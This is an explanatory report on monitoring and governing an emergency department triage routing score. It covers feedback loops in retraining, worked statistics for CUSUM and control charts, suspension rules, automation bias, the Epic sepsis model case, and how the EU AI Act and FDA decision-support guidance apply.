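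### How routing spoils the data for retraining

Acting on a prediction can change the predicted outcome. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, explain that clinicians are more likely to give preventive treatment to patients a model marks as high-risk. If the treatment works, the predicted event doesn't happen, and a correct warning looks like a false alarm. Checking the model only on untreated patients does not solve this, because most of them had low scores.

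With a routing score, the problem can build up over several rounds of retraining. In an invented example, a department sees 1,000 level 3 patients with back pain a year, and 300 of them need a bed. The model gives all 1,000 patients a score of 0.30, and those who score below 0.35 go to chairs.

1. All 1,000 patients go to chairs.
2. Staff notice 200 of the 300 who need a bed and move them. The other 100 sit in pain for hours and then go home.
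3. The hospital retrains the model on that year's records. Anyone who went home without using a bed counts as not having needed one, so the records show that 200 patients needed a bed.
4. The new score is 0.20. Staff trust it, check on these patients less often and move only 150 of them.
5. The next retraining lowers the score to 0.15.

The number of patients who need a bed stayed at 300. But when the hospital compares the score of 0.20 with the 15% of patients who moved to a bed, the score looks too cautious.

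Retraining can also preserve the opposite error, which is sending patients to beds they don't need. Intravenous fluid is easier to give to a patient in a bed, so a nurse may start a drip for someone who could have drunk water. Under a rule like Mayo's, that patient counts as having needed a bed, and the retrained model keeps routing similar patients to beds. Mayo's original labels predate the score, so it could not have influenced them, but records from after spring 2024 would be less suitable for retraining.

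One remedy is to send a small random share of low-scoring patients to beds instead of chairs. A hospital that seats 200 patients a week could give beds to 10 more who would otherwise have sat. After a year, it would have about 520 patients whose need for a bed it could judge without a chair having affected their care. If 10% of them needed a bed, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 7.4% to 12.6%. Clinicians should still review a sample of these records, because being in a bed can also affect treatment.

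*Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Pirracchio and Xia, 2023) compared six monitoring procedures in simulations of a model for unplanned readmissions. The procedures differed in what they measured and in whether they used ordinary records or data from deliberate interventions. These choices affect how quickly a hospital detects a problem and which assumptions it has to make. At a minimum, a hospital should store each patient's score, the version of the model and the route the patient actually took, since without them nobody can later work out how the score affected the outcomes used to evaluate it.

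### What to count, and how often

The table gives a possible schedule for a department that seats about 200 patients a week.

| What to count | How often | How a good result can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Moves from chair to bed | Weekly | Staff may not notice who needs a bed |
| Deterioration while waiting, such as a collapse or newly abnormal vital signs | Each case the next day, totals monthly | Staff find less if they repeat vital signs less often |
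| Time to an electrocardiogram for chest pain, antibiotics for sepsis and CT for suspected bleeding in the brain | Weekly | A good average can hide a few very long delays |
| Critical care or emergency surgery after a low-acuity route | Each case within days | Some cases are unavoidable on any route |
| Admission after a low-acuity route | Monthly | Staff may overlook patients who needed admission |
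| Returns within 72 hours, with and without admission | Monthly | Patients may go to another hospital |
| Deaths within 30 days | Each known case, totals quarterly | Hospital records miss deaths at home |
| Overrides in each direction, with reasons | Weekly | Staff may accept wrong advice |
| All of these by age, race, language and disability | Quarterly | Small groups give uncertain rates |

The department should measure treatment times for every patient, including those who start in beds. For the other measures, it should compare seated patients with similar patients from before the change rather than rely on a department-wide average.

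Subgroup results need a longer monitoring period. If 20 of the 200 patients seated each week need an interpreter, three months of data will cover about 260 of them. If 10% of these patients move to a bed, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 14%. A large gap would be visible within three months, but a gap of two percentage points would take years to confirm. Reading individual cases is more useful while the numbers are small.

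### A control chart for moves from chair to bed

A control chart shows whether a count has changed by more than chance would explain. *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool* (Schinkel, Boerman and colleagues, 2023) applies this kind of method, called statistical process control, to a model that predicts blood culture results in emergency departments.

Suppose a department seats 200 patients a week and normally moves 20 of them to a bed. The standard deviation of the weekly count is √(200 × 0.1 × 0.9), or 4.2. A simple chart raises an alarm when the count is more than three standard deviations above normal, which here means 33 or more.

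That rule catches sudden failures but is slow to detect a gradual rise. A cumulative sum chart (CUSUM) adds up small excesses from week to week. In this example, which uses invented counts, each week's excess is the count minus 22, the running total can't fall below zero, and a total above 20 raises an alarm.

| Week | Moved to a bed | Count minus 22 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | −1 | 0 |
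| 2 | 18 | −4 | 0 |
| 3 | 25 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 27 | 5 | 8 |
| 5 | 24 | 2 | 10 |
| 6 | 29 | 7 | 17 |
| 7 | 26 | 4 | 21 (alarm) |

No single week came close to 33, but the CUSUM raised an alarm in week 7. If the true average rose from 20 to 26 a week, the CUSUM would take about 6 weeks on average to detect the change, and the simple chart about 12. At these settings, the CUSUM would produce a false alarm only once in several years.

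An alarm should start an investigation, because something other than the score may have caused it. In Mayo's 2026 pilot, far fewer seated patients moved to a bed when one physician worked only in the vertical area. A fall in the number of these moves also deserves attention, because staff may have stopped noticing who needs a bed.

The fixed limits also assume that conditions stay the same, but they change if the hospital updates the model or staff come to trust it more. Feng and colleagues designed a CUSUM with limits that adjust to such changes. In simulations, they also examined how too much trust in a model can delay detecting that its performance has declined.

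### When to stop

Statistical rules are too slow to be the only protection against serious harm. Suppose 5 in 1,000 seated patients die, go to intensive care or need emergency surgery, which is one a week in the same department, or four in four weeks. Suppose also that the department suspends the score if it counts 10 or more in any four-week block. By chance alone, this would happen in about 0.8% of blocks, or roughly once in nine years. But if the rate of serious outcomes doubled, each block would have only a 28% chance of triggering the rule. The rule would take about 14 weeks on average to trigger, and by then 14 additional patients would have had a serious outcome.

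With a lower limit, the department would suspend the score sooner but would also suspend it unnecessarily more often. With a limit of seven cases, it would suspend a harmless score in about 11% of blocks, or more than once a year. During a suspension, beds fill up and more patients wait without having seen a physician.

The department should therefore review every serious case as well as keeping the count. A single case is enough to suspend the score for everyone if the patient collapsed because the software had read a missing blood pressure as normal. If a patient with normal vital signs had an unforeseeable stroke in a chair, the department can reasonably keep using the score while it reviews similar cases.

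### Trusting a score too much, or ignoring it

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on a computer's suggestions. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) says it can lead users to follow wrong advice or to fail to act because no prompt appeared. This matters at a busy triage desk because, according to the same document, the bias increases in urgent situations, when users have little time to consider other information.

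The override rate alone doesn't show whether nurses are using good judgement. Suppose two nurses each see 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong, and each overrides 50. One nurse corrects 40 of the wrong recommendations and changes 10 good ones. The other corrects 5 and changes 45 good ones. Both agree with the score 95% of the time, but the first nurse makes triage safer and the second makes it worse. The hospital has to follow up the patients to find out whose overrides helped, as the results on nurse agreement with TriageGO also suggest.

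Changes in the override rate are still informative. If overrides fall from 10% to 2% while the score's accuracy stays the same, staff may have stopped checking it. If they rise to 50%, the score may have drifted, or staff may know about a problem the score doesn't capture. Safety data are also hard to interpret when staff ignore the score's advice, as in the Maastricht trial.

Managers should not set a target for how often nurses agree with the score. A nurse should be able to give a low-scoring patient a bed without writing a long justification. Sending a high-scoring patient to a chair is riskier, so the hospital could reasonably ask for a second opinion.

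### The sepsis model that Michigan switched off

Epic Systems, which makes hospital record software, supplied a model to warn staff about patients at risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Wong and colleagues reported in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2021 that the model's AUC was 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, well below the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported. At the alert threshold they studied, the model flagged 18% of stays but missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis.

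The model also drifted. Finlayson and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2021 that COVID-19 had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. The model produced many spurious alerts, and the hospital's committee for clinical AI switched it off in April 2020.

The spurious alerts were easy to notice because they interrupted people's work. The missed patients triggered no alert, so the hospital could find them only by identifying every case of sepsis and checking what the model had predicted. Missed patients are also hard to detect with a routing score. Staff soon notice if the score fills beds with patients who have sprained ankles, but they get no alert when it sends a patient with early sepsis to a chair.

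### Downtime and the power to suspend

Staff need a written fallback for when the software fails, usually the ordinary triage level plus the physician's judgement. They should practise it, because nurses who have relied on a score for two years may be slower without it. The software should show "no score" when an essential input is missing, because a default score of zero would route the patient as low risk.

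The charge nurse and the senior physician on each shift should each be able to suspend the score without waiting for the vendor or a committee. Someone then has to reassess the patients already in chairs, because a faulty score may have put them there. Restarting the score should require a physician, a nurse and a data specialist who can explain what went wrong and show that it is fixed. If the vendor changes the model, the hospital should repeat the relevant tests before using the new version.

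### The EU AI Act

The Act lists emergency healthcare patient triage systems as high-risk (Annex III, point 5(d)). They are allowed, but their developers must meet requirements for risk management, data quality, documentation and human oversight, among others. Under Article 26, hospitals that use such a system must monitor how it works and assign trained people to oversee it. They must also suspend it and report the problem if they have reason to think it poses a risk.

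The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give an example of a high-risk system: a tool that prioritises ED patients without performing a clinical assessment. A routing score would probably qualify too, since it affects who sees a physician first. Under the draft, a system stays on the high-risk list even if a nurse confirms each recommendation. The draft excludes a tool that estimates healing times for bed management from point 5(d), so an admission score that a European hospital used only to plan inpatient beds might also fall outside that point.

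The draft dates from May 2026 and is not binding. The Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026).

The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July, postponed them to one of two dates:

| Legal route | Duties apply from |
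|---|---|
| Listed in Annex III, such as a triage system that is not a medical device | 2 December 2027 |
| Covered by product law in Annex I, such as a medical device that needs an outside conformity assessment | 2 August 2028 |

A score that estimates an individual patient's medical risk may well be a medical device, which would point to the later date. But the law firm Osborne Clarke, in *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026), reads the draft as applying both routes to a triage tool that is also a device. The draft's wording is less clear, because it uses the Annex III route for triage tools that the device route does not cover. Until the Commission settles this, December 2027 is the safer date to plan for.

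Systems already in use before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The regulation does not specify whether routine retraining counts as a significant change. If a regulator decided that it does, a hospital might avoid retraining a drifting model to keep the exemption.

### The FDA's guidance on decision-support software

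US law excludes some software for health professionals from the definition of a medical device. The FDA issued its current guidance on this exclusion on 29 January 2026. The guidance is not binding, but it shows how the FDA interprets the four conditions that software must meet:

1. **It does not analyse medical images, signals or patterns.** A single set of vital signs at triage generally passes. Software that analyses a seated patient's hourly heart rate and oxygen readings to detect deterioration does not.
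2. **It uses medical information about the patient or other medical information, such as clinical guidelines.** Age, complaint and routine vital signs should pass.
3. **It supports the professional's judgement and does not direct it.** The FDA will tolerate a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate, but the National Law Review points out that the guidance does not explain how it will judge this.
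4. **The professional can independently review the basis for the recommendation.** The FDA does not consider software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to meet this condition, because the user is unlikely to have enough time.

The fourth condition is the main obstacle for a routing score, because a triage nurse has only a few minutes. In one example that closely resembles routing, the FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements for software that assigns patients with chronic low back pain to a care pathway for a professional to review. The software remains a regulated device if the patients have acute back pain from an injury or another emergency.

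A developer would have a weak argument that a score run on everyone at the door does not inform critical decisions. Choosing a chair for a patient with a sprained ankle may not be critical, but part of the score's purpose is to separate that patient from one with early sepsis. Secret cut-offs, such as TriageGO's, would make it even harder to show that a nurse can review the basis for a recommendation. The developer of a tool that only forecasts how many inpatient beds the hospital will need has a better case, because US law separately excludes software for a hospital's administrative support.

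### Does a paper decision tree count?

Neither the EU AI Act nor the FDA's software guidance seems to cover a three-rule diagram like the one Mayo's staff followed. The Act defines an AI system as "machine-based", and the FDA's guidance concerns software functions, but nurses read the rules from a sheet of paper and applied them without software. The original model ran on a computer, but staff did not use it to route patients.

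The answer could change if the hospital built the same three rules into its triage software, as Hodgson and colleagues suggest. The Act is not meant to cover systems whose rules come solely from people, but an algorithm produced the first version of Mayo's tree, which staff then revised. Simplicity alone would not exempt the software, because the EU's new list of AI technologies includes expert systems, which are often sets of written rules. In the US, the software would have to meet the FDA's four conditions. A nurse can check three rules in seconds, which weakens the FDA's reason for excluding time-sensitive tools, but the guidance makes no exception for simple ones.

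The patient's risk is the same whether the nurse reads the rule on paper or on a screen, because a frail 85-year-old at level 4 goes to a chair either way. The paper version keeps no log. The hospital can reconstruct most of the tree's recommendations from the triage level and the complaint, but it can't tell whether the over-capacity rule applied unless someone recorded when the team leader declared the department full.
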